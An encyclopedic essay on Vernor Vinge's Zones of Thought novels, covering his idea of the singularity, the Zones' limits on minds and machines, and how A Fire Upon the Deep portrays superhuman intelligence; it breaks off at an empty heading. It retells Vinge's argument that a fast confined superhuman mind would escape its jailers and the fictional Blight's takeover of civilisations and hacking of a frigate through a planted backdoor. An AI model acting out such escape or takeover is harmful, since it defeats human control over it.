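# Graded intelligence by physical region in Vernor Vinge's Zones of Thought novels

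## Why Vinge invented the Zones

The Zones of Thought are concentric regions of an imaginary Milky Way, each with its own physical limits on intelligence and technology. The American writer Vernor Vinge set three novels in them, beginning with *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). The Unthinking Depths, where human-level thought is impossible, are at the galactic centre. The Slow Zone, which contains Earth, surrounds them. Next is the Beyond, where ships can travel faster than light and machines can think as well as people do. The outermost region is the Transcend, home of the superhuman beings that the novels' characters call Powers. Vinge invented the Zones to get around a difficulty created by his own forecast that people would soon create minds greater than theirs.

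### Vinge and the technological singularity

Vinge (1944–2024) trained as a mathematician, took his doctorate in 1971, and moved into computing in the mid-1970s (*Bibliography for Vernor Vinge*, Vinge 1993). He taught both subjects at San Diego State University until he retired in 2000 to write full-time. He began publishing stories in 1965. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*, his reputation dates from *True Names* (1981), a novella about hackers in an early version of cyberspace.

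Outside fiction, Vinge is known mostly for the technological singularity, his term for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which people cannot foresee events. He reasoned that if engineers can build a machine as intelligent as a person, a more intelligent one should follow soon afterwards. Such machines would then take over invention, including the invention of still better minds, and progress would become too fast for people to follow. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

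The claim about foresight is stronger than the familiar point that inventions have surprising consequences. Vinge explained the difference in Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, a 2012 interview. If Mark Twain were brought to the twenty-first century, he would understand it within a day or two because somebody could explain it to him, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Vinge thought that people after a singularity would be in the goldfish's position, and that more information would not help them.

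In his slides for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge took the word "singularity" from mathematics, for a place where some regularity breaks down, and from physics, for a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. Nothing has to become infinite in his sense of the word, though it misleads some readers because a mathematical singularity is often a point at which a function goes to infinity. He first used the term this way in 1982, on a panel at a conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, and he claimed little credit beyond the name. The statistician I. J. Good had described the runaway in the 1960s, arguing that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task also surpasses them at designing machines.

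Vinge's 1993 paper also distinguishes weak from strong superhumanity, which matters for the novels. A weakly superhuman mind is equivalent to a human one but runs faster, while a strongly superhuman mind is also better in kind.

### A future nobody could write

Vinge liked hard science fiction, which tries to stay within what science allows, on the scale of the British novelist Olaf Stapledon, with interstellar empires and very long histories. He told Blaschke in *Vernor Vinge*, a 2003 interview for the magazine *Strange Horizons*, that the singularity brought these two tastes into conflict. Interstellar empires are far in the future, so if superhuman minds arrive within decades, the empires will belong to them, and a novel that puts recognisable people in charge of one is bad extrapolation. Vinge could not write a novel about the real inhabitants instead, because neither he nor his readers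 were post-human enough to understand them. In the 1993 paper he described his fellow writers as facing "an opaque wall across the future", and he thought that even empires confined to one solar system now lay behind it.

There are two difficulties here, one about plausibility and one about what a human author can depict. Vinge had run into the second as a teenager. In 1962, in his last year of high school, he planned a story about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001), he recalls describing the plot to his younger sister, who found it dull except for the part about a chimpanzee that the experimenters test the link on first. He wrote that part up as "Bookworm, Run!", intending to go on to "the important story, the one with a human hero". John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, bought the chimpanzee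 story and published it in 1966.

Lifeboat Foundation's *Author Vernor Vinge*, which credits Vinge's story collection for the anecdote, gives Campbell's reply to the human version as "Sorry — you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." This is Vinge's recollection at second hand, though it fits the plan he describes in his own introduction. The reply also explains why the first story worked. The chimpanzee's enhancements bring it up to roughly human intelligence, which Vinge knew from experience. The same enhancements in a human would have produced a hero more intelligent than any author who could write about him.

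In notes that he added to his paper in 2003, which appear in *Technological Singularity* (2013), Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers have "a bag of tricks" for such cases. Some deny that superhuman machines are possible, and some keep them at a safe distance from the plot. Writers can also use a disaster large enough to set civilisation back to a level they can describe.

Vinge's earlier solution was to skip the singularity. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people travel into the far future inside stasis fields, which suspend time for whatever they enclose, and emerge to find Earth abandoned. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the singularity apparently happened while they were shut away, and the rest of humanity vanished into it. The survivors, who have a murder to solve, still have ordinary human abilities. This is an elegant way to avoid the event, but an author who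 wants crowded skies, trade and wars between species cannot get them from a nearly empty planet.

### A singularity laid out in space

Vinge used the Zones to make superhuman intelligence depend on place. In the Lightspeed interview, he called them an attempt to get around the limits that the singularity imposes on science-fiction writers. He acknowledged that they rest on a "magical assumption" that superhuman intelligence is impossible in certain parts of the galaxy. That assumption alone allows human characters to live thousands of years from now and still be people, provided they live in the right region.

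He said the other boundaries were a kind of bonus. He added a region where ships can travel faster than light but superhuman minds still cannot exist, and another where even human-level minds fail. This let him set several kinds of story in one universe. Tales of slow voyages between stars, space operas with fast ships and novels about superintelligence normally belong to successive eras of an imagined history, as technology improves. In Vinge's galaxy they happen at the same time, at different distances from the centre.

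He described the Zones to Blaschke as "a very tunable restriction on progress". A disaster lowers technology to one level for everybody, whereas the Zones let him set the level for each scene by choosing where it takes place, and change it mid-chapter by moving the ship. Around the time *The Children of the Sky* came out in 2011, he gave his shortest explanation in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens, it will be "very obvious"*, an interview for the site io9. He said the series makes the singularity spatial instead of temporal, with each Zone a different stage. A ship flying outward therefore reaches stages that a civilisation would otherwise have to wait for.

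In *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, McCauley (2009) asked about the Zones as an explanation for the absence of aliens, and Vinge replied that the notion was "just a fiction to make these stories possible". In the io9 interview he added that in reality, he thought, "we're all in the Slow Zone". Taken literally, the second remark would contradict his forecast, since nobody in the Slow Zone can build a superhuman mind. But he had told McCauley that the forecast was on track, so he more likely meant that no region of the real galaxy has more permissive physical laws than ours. Neither remark supports reading the novels as a covert argument that intelligence has a ceiling, and Vinge expected no such barrier on Earth, or at least none imposed by physics.

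McCauley's question concerned the Fermi paradox. The galaxy is old and has a vast number of stars. If intelligent life arises on more than a very few planets, some civilisation should have had time to spread widely or build something visible from Earth, but astronomers have found no sign of one. Vinge connected this lack of evidence with the singularity in two distinct ways.

In Kelly's *Singular Visionary* (2010), an interview from the mid-1990s, Vinge mentioned two standard theories of why we have not met aliens: that civilisations destroy themselves, and that they become so strange that nobody can interact with them. He had come to favour the second because he could see humanity growing strange. A singularity would cause this change, and the aliens would still exist after going through theirs.

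The other is a parallel, which is a much weaker claim. The singularity and the missing aliens are both great unknowns, one in the near future and the other out in space. In 2003 Vinge called them almost "the dual of each other", a mathematical term for a pair of problems that mirror one another, and in 2009 he called the Fermi question the "space-like analog" of speculation about our own future. By then he was no longer arguing for the explanation, and when asked why the sky looks empty, he said that he had no idea.

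The Zones make the parallel literal, because distance in the novels hides what time hides in Vinge's forecast. They also resolve the paradox within the story, because Earth lies in a region that no faster-than-light ship or signal can enter, and the busy civilisations and the Powers are thousands of light years further out.

### The books and the notes inside the manuscript

Vinge first worked out most of the series' background, both the Zones and the Tines, a species whose individuals are packs of doglike animals. Then, over the Christmas break of 1987/88, he wrote "The Blabber", a novella that is a sequel to a novel he had not yet written. It appeared in November 1988. Vinge (1993), in *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, says that having the sequel in print sometimes made planning harder but more often gave him "boundary conditions" to work towards.

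Vinge drafted most of *A Fire Upon the Deep* during a year's leave in 1988–89. The chapters on the Tines' planet went smoothly, but he had trouble with the other half, which follows a woman named Ravna through the Beyond. In the first draft she was a secret agent working against a warlike empire that had released the novel's monster to avoid losing a war. Vinge got as far as the destruction of the communications hub Relay, decided this version was too weak, and started that half again. One benefit of the rewrite was a new role for Pham Nuwen, a man from the Slow Zone, which let him describe firsthand the inner regions and what Powers are like.

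The novel came out in 1992 and shared the 1993 Hugo Award, a major science fiction prize, with Connie Willis's *Doomsday Book*. *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) is a prequel about a younger Pham Nuwen in the Slow Zone. Vinge spoke loosely of prequels set 10,000 years earlier, but The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction puts the gap at nearer 30,000. *The Children of the Sky* (2011) continues the first book's story two years after it ends and takes place entirely on the Tines' planet.

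Readers know more than usual about how Vinge devised the Zones, because he put comments in his fiction the way programmers put them in code. From 1979 he typed a caret at the start of any line he did not want printed, so he could keep comments in the same file as the story. By the end, they made up about a quarter of the manuscript of *A Fire Upon the Deep*. They included ideas, doubts, queries from friends who read drafts, and corrections to make elsewhere in the book. He tagged the comments and searched for them with grep, a standard text-search program. He stripped them out before sending the novel to its publisher, Tor.

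Vinge's notes on the novel survived in his own copy. In April 1993 Brad Templeton, who ran the online publisher ClariNet, suggested including them on a CD-ROM he was assembling of that year's Hugo and Nebula fiction. The disc offered the novel with more than 70,000 words of notes in hypertext, according to *Hugo - Nebula Anthology 1993*, a website that has since put that version online. The notes are the best evidence for what Vinge thought the Zones were, but they need careful reading. Vinge warned that they are often cryptic and inconsistent, that he had not rechecked the arithmetic, and that later books might contradict them. In 1993 he also revised them for clarity and added replies to points readers had raised, so an undated note may be hindsight.

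### The story of *A Fire Upon the Deep*

Researchers from Straumli Realm, a human civilisation high in the Beyond, enter the lowest part of the Transcend to open an ancient archive and unknowingly revive the Blight, a hostile superintelligence that has been dormant for billions of years. One ship escapes with a family, a cargo of children in suspended animation and the Countermeasure, a device that can destroy the Blight. It lands near the inner edge of the Beyond on the world of the Tines, who have a medieval society. A faction of Tines kills the parents, and the two waking children, Jefri and Johanna, end up on opposite sides of a local war. The Blight spreads through the Beyond and enslaves whole populations. At Relay, Ravna Bergsndot, the only human on the staff, meets Pham Nuwen, whom a Power named Old One has rebuilt from remains in a wrecked ship to serve as its agent. The Blight destroys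 Relay and kills Old One, which loads part of its knowledge into Pham as it dies. Pham and Ravna flee inward with two traders from a plantlike species called Skroderiders, and learn on the way that the Blight can take control of any Skroderider. They reach the Tines' world with the Blight's fleet close behind, and Pham dies setting off the Countermeasure, which pushes the Slow Zone outward by thousands of light years. This destroys the Blight, but thousands of civilisations also lose faster-than-light travel and the thinking machines they depend on, and trillions die. Ravna and the children are stranded on the Tines' world, now deep in the Slow Zone.

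When the io9 interviewer suggested that the Blight was a singularity gone wrong, Vinge half agreed, then offered another reading, in which the evil was already there from something that happened long before and the humans blundered into it. He also ranked the Blight low among superhuman beings, calling it a "bottom feeder", one of the few of its kind that try to make a living at the border between the Transcend and the regions below.

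## How the limit on intelligence changes across the galaxy

Three borders divide Vinge's galaxy into Zones. The outermost, where the Blight operates, separates the Beyond from the Transcend. Chapter 8 of *A Fire Upon the Deep* comes closest to mapping the Zones, when Ravna shows Pham the whole spiral from her window at Relay, 20,000 light-years above the disc. The Zones themselves can't be seen, but in the description that follows they roughly match the distribution of the galaxy's mass. The Unthinking Depths extend into the bright core, while the Beyond includes the stars about four-fifths of the way out and extends far enough above and below the disc to include Relay. Almost everything more than 40,000 light-years from the centre is in the Transcend, including the tips of the spiral arms and the dark between the galaxies.

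### The four Zones from the centre outward

Machines are as limited as minds in the Unthinking Depths, where only simple devices work and nothing travels faster than light. The critic John Clute calls escape inconceivable in *Introduction* (2020), a preface to the novel. This is because a crew that drifts in can no longer work out how to leave.

The Slow Zone allows human-level thought in living creatures, but no ship or signal can travel faster than light. In Chapter 7, Pham tells Ravna about the Qeng Ho, the traders who took him from his home world as a boy. They are about as grand a civilisation as the Slow Zone can support. Their several hundred ships could reach almost a third of the speed of light, and they had settled thirty worlds in nearly 3,000 years. Nobody in the Beyond had heard of them until Pham woke up at Relay.

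In a note at the end of *Chapter 7*, which he tagged as highly important, Vinge wrote that human-equivalent machines ought to be possible in the Slow Zone, as long as nobody has to build one from scratch. *A Finite Future* (2011), an article about *A Deepness in the Sky* on the publisher Tor's website, instead describes artificial intelligence there as flatly impossible. It is hard to see why it would be, since a brain is also a physical device and brains work there. Vinge thought the difficulty was in building the machine, because a Slow Zone civilisation lacks the advanced tools, and without them the computing would take longer than such civilisations normally last. In a note to *Chapter 21* he said the same of the bottom of the Beyond, where a device designed further out can work if it is not transhuman, though the locals could not have made an artificial intelligence themselves.

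In the Beyond, ships can outrun light and machines can match people, but the region does not directly make living minds more intelligent. Ravna has always known that people from the Slow Zone have the same potential intelligence as Beyonders, though Pham's ability still surprises her. Beyonders have better automation, but they have to go to the Transcend to build a truly superhuman mind. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction credits machines in the Beyond with superhuman intelligence, which contradicts Ravna. The mistake is understandable, because some visitors from the High Beyond, with computers linked to their brains, come so close to superhuman intelligence that she thinks of them as teetering on the edge.

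The characters know of no upper limit on intelligence in the Transcend. Machines there can be more intelligent than their builders, which is how the Powers arise.

| Zone | Living minds | Machines | Faster-than-light travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | Below human level | Simple devices only | Impossible |
| Slow Zone | Human level | Computers, but no true artificial intelligence | Impossible |
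| Beyond | Human level | Human-level intelligence, better with distance from the centre | Works, faster with distance from the centre |
| Transcend | Superhuman | Superhuman | Works |

### What a mind can reach and what it has reached

The publisher's description of the 1993 paperback of *A Fire Upon the Deep* says that "a mind's potential is determined by its location in space". Location sets the highest intelligence that a mind or machine can attain, but doesn't raise it to that level. In effect, a mind performs at its own capacity or at the local limit, whichever is lower.

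The Tines live at the bottom of the Beyond, where starships work, but they fight with bows and arrows. They lag because they have had no earlier civilisation to learn from and no visitors to teach them, not because of their Zone. In Chapter 21, Ravna argues that the first inventors of anything have to work by trial and error, but her ship's library describes hundreds of routes to each invention. She can discard the dead ends and send the Tines the quickest way from medieval craft to weapons that will beat their enemies. Pham suggests guns and radios because "It worked on Canberra", his home world. Canberra was a fallen colony in the Slow Zone, where people had gone back to swords and stone castles. The two societies had ended up at much the same level of technology under quite different limits, and the same remedy suited both.

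Given time, a civilisation reaches its limit. Ravna reckons that races of human intelligence get there within a few thousand years once their technology takes off, a very short time compared with the billions of years that the Beyond has had a communications network. A civilisation's location is therefore a fair guide to its machines only if the civilisation is old. Moving outward does not by itself bring a civilisation up to the higher limit. Most of the High Beyonders Ravna meets do not look very strange, because the civilisations at the top of the Beyond are usually colonies from further down.

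Clute traces the Zones back to Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), in which the solar system leaves a region of space that has always hampered the electrical and chemical processes of thought, and everyone on Earth becomes more intelligent. Vinge's Slow Zone, at least, does not hold human brains back in this way, and Pham is no brighter at Relay than he was as a Qeng Ho captain.

### Why machines fail first

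When a ship travels inward, its software and machinery degrade long before its crew's minds do. Vinge never explains why, but the rule suggests that the limit has to fall a long way before it affects human brains, because they evolved in the Slow Zone. Engineers in the High Beyond presumably build as close to their own limit as they can, so almost any descent takes their equipment past it.

Some advanced equipment already works poorly at Relay, in the Middle Beyond. Visitors from the High Beyond wear headbands that link their minds to computers, and few can bear to take them off even though the links work poorly there. Artificial immune systems are more trouble than they are worth. In a bar in Chapter 8, a translator renders a furious alien's complaint in emotionless sentences, then stops translating when he starts to squeal and hiss. Vinge's notes describe the translators as made for particular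 pairs of languages and imperfect at this depth, but he still worried that the ones in the bar were too good.

Some goods still work lower down even though the nearly sentient factories that make them can exist only at the top of the Beyond. One example is antigravity fabric, and Relay's docks float on millions of hectares of it. Ravna calls such imports the greatest physical wealth of the Beyond.

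A review of the annotated novel, published on the technology news site Slashdot, describes both biological and mechanical thought as becoming less efficient towards the galaxy's centre. That is true of the journey as a whole but misleading about the Beyond, where only the machines get worse.

The Out of Band II, the Skroderiders' ship, has to travel to the bottom of the Beyond. In Chapter 16, Ravna helps prepare it. Much of her work is choosing what to take from Relay's archive, since memory will be short and little software will run. The ship also carries ordinary supplies, which remind her of a medieval adventure. By Chapter 33, its automation can no longer make surf for the cabin of Greenstalk, one of the Skroderiders, whose species lives on beaches. Pham then tries to install software meant for the bottom of the Beyond. Half an hour later, banging noises come from the corridor. The ship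 is dumping its water into space, the weapons he set up to guard the workshop have melted themselves and started a fire, and the diagnostic displays are repeating old reports that show nothing wrong.

The fire doesn't clearly show what a Zone does to a machine, because the ship had left Relay without its final checks and Pham, who suspected the Skroderiders, had added clumsy security code of his own. The fire also let Vinge remove exactly those abilities of Pham and the ship that were causing contradictions elsewhere in the plot, so in a note he called the scene "sort of a reverse deus ex machina".

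### Speed inside the Beyond

Ships also slow down sharply. The drive moves a ship in a series of jumps, and the ship's computers have to calculate each one. The undated blog essay *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep* reproduces the passage with the figures. In the Middle Beyond, the Out of Band II makes ten jumps a second, each a thousandth of a light-year, which comes to 36 light-years an hour. It was making almost 50 light-years an hour when it left Relay. At the very bottom of the Beyond, ships manage one light-year a day, less than a thousandth of the Out of Band II's speed at Relay.

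Vinge had trouble making this fit his plot. In his notes to *Chapter 21*, he tried assuming that the speed falls steadily with distance, and found that the ship would still be travelling at about four light-years an hour when it arrived. That is nearly a hundred times the speed he had given for the bottom, so he told himself he had better "invoke nonlinearities".

The jumps partly link intelligence to travel in the novel. If computers work less well closer to the centre, thinking machines will become stupider and ships will take longer over each jump. But this does not explain why faster-than-light travel stops altogether in the Slow Zone, where computers still run, or why brains eventually fail as well. Vinge knew the connection was weak. In a note beside the account of Pham's voyage in *Chapter 7*, he asked whether he had made it plausible that the Zones should affect both faster-than-light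 travel and intelligence. A reader identified in the notes as "jrf" answered, "Not really, so far". The passage about the jumps comes later in the book, and would have met only part of the objection.

### Pham Nuwen's voyage towards the core

Pham is the only character who has been to the edge of the Unthinking Depths. His account in *Chapter 7* begins with a Qeng Ho captain who had almost guessed that the Zones existed. The captain believed that highly advanced civilisations must exist somewhere, probably near the galactic core, where the stars are closer together and black holes might supply power. He took his entire fleet of twenty ships inward, which was exactly the wrong direction, with Pham aboard as a programmer. He planned to keep going until they met somebody or had to stop and start a colony.

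The expedition lasted a thousand years and covered 250 light-years. The Qeng Ho lived closer to the Depths than Earth is, but it was still bad luck to reach them so soon. The ships lost contact one after another, some without warning and others after signs of computer failure or gross incompetence. The remaining crews saw a pattern and guessed that some component common to all the ships was failing, but nobody connected the trouble with the region they were entering.

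Pham's ship slowed down and found a star with a barely habitable planet. By then, he thinks, the crew were right at the edge, "staggering around at about IQ 60". On the usual scale, fewer than one person in 200 scores so low, though the figure is only Pham's guess, made with a memory that freezing had damaged. He remembers fooling with the life-support system and supposes this killed them. The Zone apparently did not kill anyone directly, but it left the crew in charge of a starship they no longer understood.

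The people aboard did not notice their decline because they would have had to compare their reasoning with what it was before, which takes some of the ability they had lost. Someone who can no longer follow an argument may just think it is a bad argument. An outside standard would help, such as an old test score or a colleague somewhere else. But everyone aboard was declining together, along with the computers that might have caught their mistakes, and they had lost touch with the other ships.

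That explains the end of the voyage better than its beginning. When the first ships failed, the survivors could still think well enough to find a pattern, but they lacked the right hypothesis. As far as they knew, thought worked equally well everywhere, so when computers failed they blamed the parts. Faulty parts would have explained most of what they saw, and stopping at the nearest usable planet would then have been prudent. But the region of space was causing the failures, and stopping kept them in it. When the limit affects Pham a second time, in *Chapter 41*, he expects it because he knows about the Zones and has caused the change himself.

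### Borders that move

Captains in the Beyond know about the Zones but can still get caught in the Slow Zone, because its surface constantly shifts by small amounts and is hard to detect from a distance and harder to map. A ship working near it can end up a light-year or two inside, where its faster-than-light drive no longer works. In Chapter 16, the workers at Relay rebuild the Out of Band II as a "bottom-lugger", a ship for these conditions. They give it a ramscoop, a slower-than-light engine that collects its fuel from the thin gas between the stars, and coldsleep equipment in which the crew can wait out the trip. At the Qeng Ho's best speed, two light-years would take at least six years, so the crew would get home, but out of date.

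Bottom-luggers also track the shifts, and people post the latest observations to newsgroups. From these, Ravna estimates about a one per cent chance that her ship will need more than sixty days to reach Jefri. She tells him to expect it in about thirty, and after some hesitation she explains what could delay it, since the people helping him may be relying on the date. The ship then runs into the worst Zone storm in that region for a thousand years. The storm and damage to the ship's drive raise the estimate to 120 days.

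In Chapter 41 Pham explains that the storm came from the ship's destination, where the Countermeasure was trying to act with nobody to direct it. Once he takes control, it first pulls the border of the Slow Zone inward. For a few minutes the Tines' world is in the equivalent of the High Beyond, or perhaps even the Low Transcend. The device draws its power from the local sun, which dims until the stars are the brightest lights in the sky. The Blight's fleet is close enough to benefit, and the time until it arrives drops from nearly two days to two hours and then to minutes.

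Then the border comes back. Pham compares its first movement to the sea withdrawing before a tsunami, and he believes that something very far away has heard the device and is responding. The surge traps the fleet thirty light-years short of its target. Earlier fighting destroyed the fleet's ramscoop ships, so the rest will need about a thousand years to finish the journey. Pham cannot tell whether the Slow Zone will rise by a thousand light-years or ten thousand. It may reach the Transcend and seal the Blight where it is.

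Many people die because their machines fail in the enlarged Slow Zone. Brains still work there, as Ravna's and the Tines' do, but every civilisation loses its starships and thinking machines together. Ravna expects the Countermeasure to kill a million civilisations, and thinks of the trillions of people further out who lived in peace. The Tines' world also ends up in the Slow Zone, but the Tines lose nothing they had. Just before the surge, the Tinish engineer Scrupilo looks at Ravna's ship and wonders how many centuries it will be before his people can build one. After the surge they cannot build one, however much they learn, as long as the border stays where it is.

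In *A Fire Upon the Deep ending* (1997), a mailing-list post, the programmer Hal Finney called the book one of his favourite science fiction novels but complained that its ending was so destructive. He also tried to work out how long the damage would last. As Sherwood (1997) quotes him in *re: A Fire Upon the Deep ending*, Finney took the Zones to be shrinking at 710 metres per second, or about 2,000 light-years in a billion years. If an earlier surge had pushed the Slow Zone out past the Transcend, it would have needed five billion years to shrink the 10,000 light-years or so to its present position. Finney thought this was too long for the history in the book. But the prologue puts the Blight's previous reign five billion years in the past, so his estimate fits the story rather well, and Vinge may have chosen the rate with that in mind.

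### Natural or made?

The characters do not know where the Zones came from. The Beyond's records go back billions of years, and the Zones have existed throughout, though perhaps slightly further out than now. Ravna calls them "a natural protection" and says that without them minds like hers would probably not exist. She compares the Beyond to the deep ocean, which beings at the surface can fish in and poison but cannot easily enter. "Natural" here might mean that nobody made the Zones, or only that her people did nothing to get the protection.

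The ending of *A Fire Upon the Deep* shows that somebody can move the borders between the Zones, but it does not prove that somebody made the Zones. When Pham speaks of a designer beyond the Powers, he is talking about the Countermeasure. *A Finite Future* nevertheless treats the Zones as the work of superhuman beings with unknown motives, and *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep* goes further and takes the book as proof that they are artificial.

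A better argument for design is that the Unthinking Depths are oddly selective. The Low Golden Willow (1997), replying to Finney under a pseudonym in *Re: A Fire Upon the Deep ending*, points out that they suppress human thought but leave human metabolism alone. Thought and digestion both depend on chemistry, so a natural law that stopped one might be expected to interfere with the other. An artificial mechanism could affect only thought. Finney thought such a mechanism would be overkill if its purpose was to confine the Powers to the Transcend and leave the rest of the galaxy to lesser races. The outermost border would indeed do that without the other two.

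*Re: A Fire Upon the Deep ending* (Finney, 1997) quotes Carl Feynman, another member of the list, who had asked Vinge a few years earlier where the Zones came from. According to Feynman, Vinge said he had meant them to be artificial, made by something as far above the Powers as the Powers are above people, but that nothing in the book depends on this.

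## How the novel shows minds that are better and not merely faster

Vinge believed that people cannot understand a mind far above their own, but the plot of *A Fire Upon the Deep* required several such minds, so he mostly avoids showing the Powers directly. Ravna and her colleagues sell them data, try to classify them and live with the consequences of their actions. The one Power that talks to Ravna speaks through Pham. Vinge describes a superhuman mind from the inside when the Blight wakes in the prologue and again when Pham dies, and both times the narrator warns that the description will fall short.

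### Fast minds and better ones

Vinge explained the difference between weak and strong superhumanity in a paper in March 1993, the year after the novel came out. He was arguing with Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his ideas about nanotechnology, who thought that people could confine a superhuman machine and safely use its results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined at home, with little access to the outside, by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. Given some years of their own time, the prisoners would find a way out. A year for them would be about half a minute for the jailers. Vinge called this weak superhumanity and thought such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. He did not say why, but three weeks outside would be more than 50,000 years inside, and elsewhere in the paper he wrote that a mind that never grows would look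 like "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years.

Strong superhumanity would be more than faster thinking, though Vinge found it hard to say precisely what it would be like. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and wondered whether a thousand years of living as a dog would ever lead it to a human insight.

Vinge thought that much speculation about superintelligence was based only on the weak kind, and that the strong kind was the better guide to life after a singularity. He thought a strongly superhuman mind would probably be a "Society of Mind", the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's name for a mind made up of many simpler agents, and that some of its parts might be as capable as people. Some of these human-level parts might do nothing except process signals. The Powers in the novel use people in much this way.

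### Studying the Powers from below

Applied Theology is the Beyond's academic subject for people who deal with Powers. In Chapter 8, Ravna reckons that perhaps a third of it is about how to get close to a Power and survive. She tells Pham that comparing how Powers treat people to how people treat animals is not a good analogy, but it is the only safe one. People treat animals with ingenuity, cruelty and charity, and sometimes wipe them out. Each of these has a million elaborations in the Transcend. By this analogy, a person would have to study for a very long time to understand what a Power wants, just as a fish would to understand what people want.

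The scholars therefore classify Powers by behaviour. They class Old One as a variant of the "Type 73 pattern", which is rarely malicious. They believe the Blight is a "Class Two perversion", a malevolent Power that preys on the peoples of the High Beyond. The Known Net, the Beyond's communications network, records about one such perversion a century and lists their normal lifespan as ten years. According to a network post reproduced in *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep*, some are weapons that newly superhuman races never disarmed, and others are badly made jokes by Powers that have since gone.

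The writer of the post uses this to forecast about thirteen dangerous years for the civilisations nearby. But the Blight is not a Class Two perversion and does not follow the pattern. *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep* blames the characters for assuming human motives and for trusting the historical record. Blaming them for trusting the record seems harsh, because anyone who cannot follow a Power's reasons has to predict its behaviour from what earlier Powers did, even though that gives no warning of a new kind of Power.

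The scholars also have little time to study any one Power. According to *Chapter 7*, few Powers stay communicative for more than five or ten years. They lose interest, grow into something different or die, and nobody in the Beyond can tell which. There are a million explanations, thousands of them supposedly from the Powers themselves. Ravna guesses that intelligence brings change with it. Animals change only as fast as natural selection lets them. Technology brings change much faster, and in the Transcend the next step can come so fast that it destroys whoever started it. She is therefore not surprised that the Powers do not last either.

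A friend who commented on Vinge's drafts asked whether the Powers really vanish or only become less comprehensible. Vinge did not settle this in the novel, but he leaned towards the second in his 1993 paper. He wrote that a mind must keep growing to live indefinitely, and wondered what fellow-feeling it could eventually have for the mind it used to be. A Power that had lost touch with its own past in this way would be unlikely to keep answering messages from Relay.

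In Gizmodo's 2011 piece *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, Vinge said that the Transcend has more variety than people think of when they imagine empires. He added that some of its beings are like superintelligent plants, but he did not explain what they do.

### The Blight wakes

Vinge (1992) begins the *Prolog* by admitting, "Even the omniscient viewpoint quails." An omniscient narrator can report what anybody is thinking, so Vinge is warning that such a report will not be enough here.

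The archive that the researchers open is dead storage, but it contains recipes that their machines follow. The researchers build a local network faster than anything at home and keep adding to it. Within about a year the network has become superhuman, almost without their noticing, and the computers they brought are only front ends to the machines that the recipes suggested.

Vinge first shows a mind that is better and not merely faster through two characters who began as copies of humans. A few weeks earlier, the archaeologists started some "ego-level programs" based on two of their number, Sjana and Arne. The copies now hide inside the network from the mind that is forming there, which the narrator calls the overness. The link between them is barely wider than the one between two people, so they remain separate and can still hold a conversation. At one point their thinking stops for a moment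 because a shadow has passed over the part of the network they were using, and even the shadow is "something more than human". The overness has not attacked them, and may not have seen them. This scene works better than most of what follows because the copies already know far more than any reader, yet they matter no more to the overness than wild animals do to people.

Vinge then switches to the Blight's point of view, though he wrote in a note, "I really don't want to have a Blight PoV -- too bad!" From here he conveys its superhumanity mainly by stretching time. When the Blight is less than an hour from being ready to spread between the stars, each hour is longer to it than all the time before. Soon the same is true of each second. Part of it, below its highest consciousness, searches the humans' databases just to be sure, and wastes thousands of microseconds because their oldest network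 is no faster than light. It discovers that a hundred hours ago somebody loaded a data container onto an armed frigate, which has just taken off. The Blight abandons its schedule, and in ten seconds it changes more than a human civilisation does in ten thousand years.

The Blight's only weapon is a communications laser that cannot even melt steel at the frigate's range. The frigate's crew have shut down most of their sensors so that nothing can reach their computers. But the ship cannot jump safely if its computer ignores the one sensor that reports serious faults in the drive. The Blight finds that sensor and flickers the laser on it. The computer responds, and the Blight gets in through a backdoor it had prepared earlier, with milliseconds to spare. It shuts down the controls, but the drive has already started a mechanical process that no software can stop, and the frigate explodes. Meanwhile,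 a clumsy freighter carrying the Countermeasure jumps to safety, and the Blight scarcely notices.

The attack on the sensor is clever, but a good human hacker could have planned it with a few months and the ship's manuals, so only the deadline makes it superhuman. A human-equivalent mind running millions of times faster could presumably have done the same, which makes the scene a better illustration of weak superhumanity than of strong. The freighter's escape even counts against the Blight, which chased the wrong ship. Vinge explains that somebody built blind spots into the Blight from the beginning, along with the poison that can kill it. In his notes he decided that the Blight must believe it has won, and that it later realises offstage that it has been fooled.

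Once the frigate is gone, the Blight has feelings, or "things more, and less, than a human might feel". "Try emotions", the narrator proposes, and goes through elation, horror, frustration, suspicion and relief. Frustration is the closest to its human equivalent. When the Blight grows calm a little later, the narrator considers calling its mood triumph but decides that "simple hunger" might be more accurate. Vinge had also written a line asking what emotion a fungus needs, since it simply spreads. He cut it only because the Countermeasure looks like mould and the two images clashed. Vinge says that the emotions are a translation. They still drive the plot as emotions ordinarily do, because suspicion and panic make the Blight search itself for the poison.

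The least human idea in the prologue is about self-awareness and does not depend on speed. The narrator calls self-awareness "much over-rated" and says that most automation works better as part of a whole, without knowing itself. The network at the laboratory has the potential for self-awareness "and occasionally the need", as if it could be conscious only when necessary. The idea returns later in the novel, when a character quoted in *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep* wonders whether the Blight's territory contains any self-aware minds or only billions of remote-controlled devices, and when the Countermeasure finishes its task without a conscious thought. Vinge does not develop the idea very far, but it suggests how a better mind might be organized differently from a human one.

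### Old One and its agent

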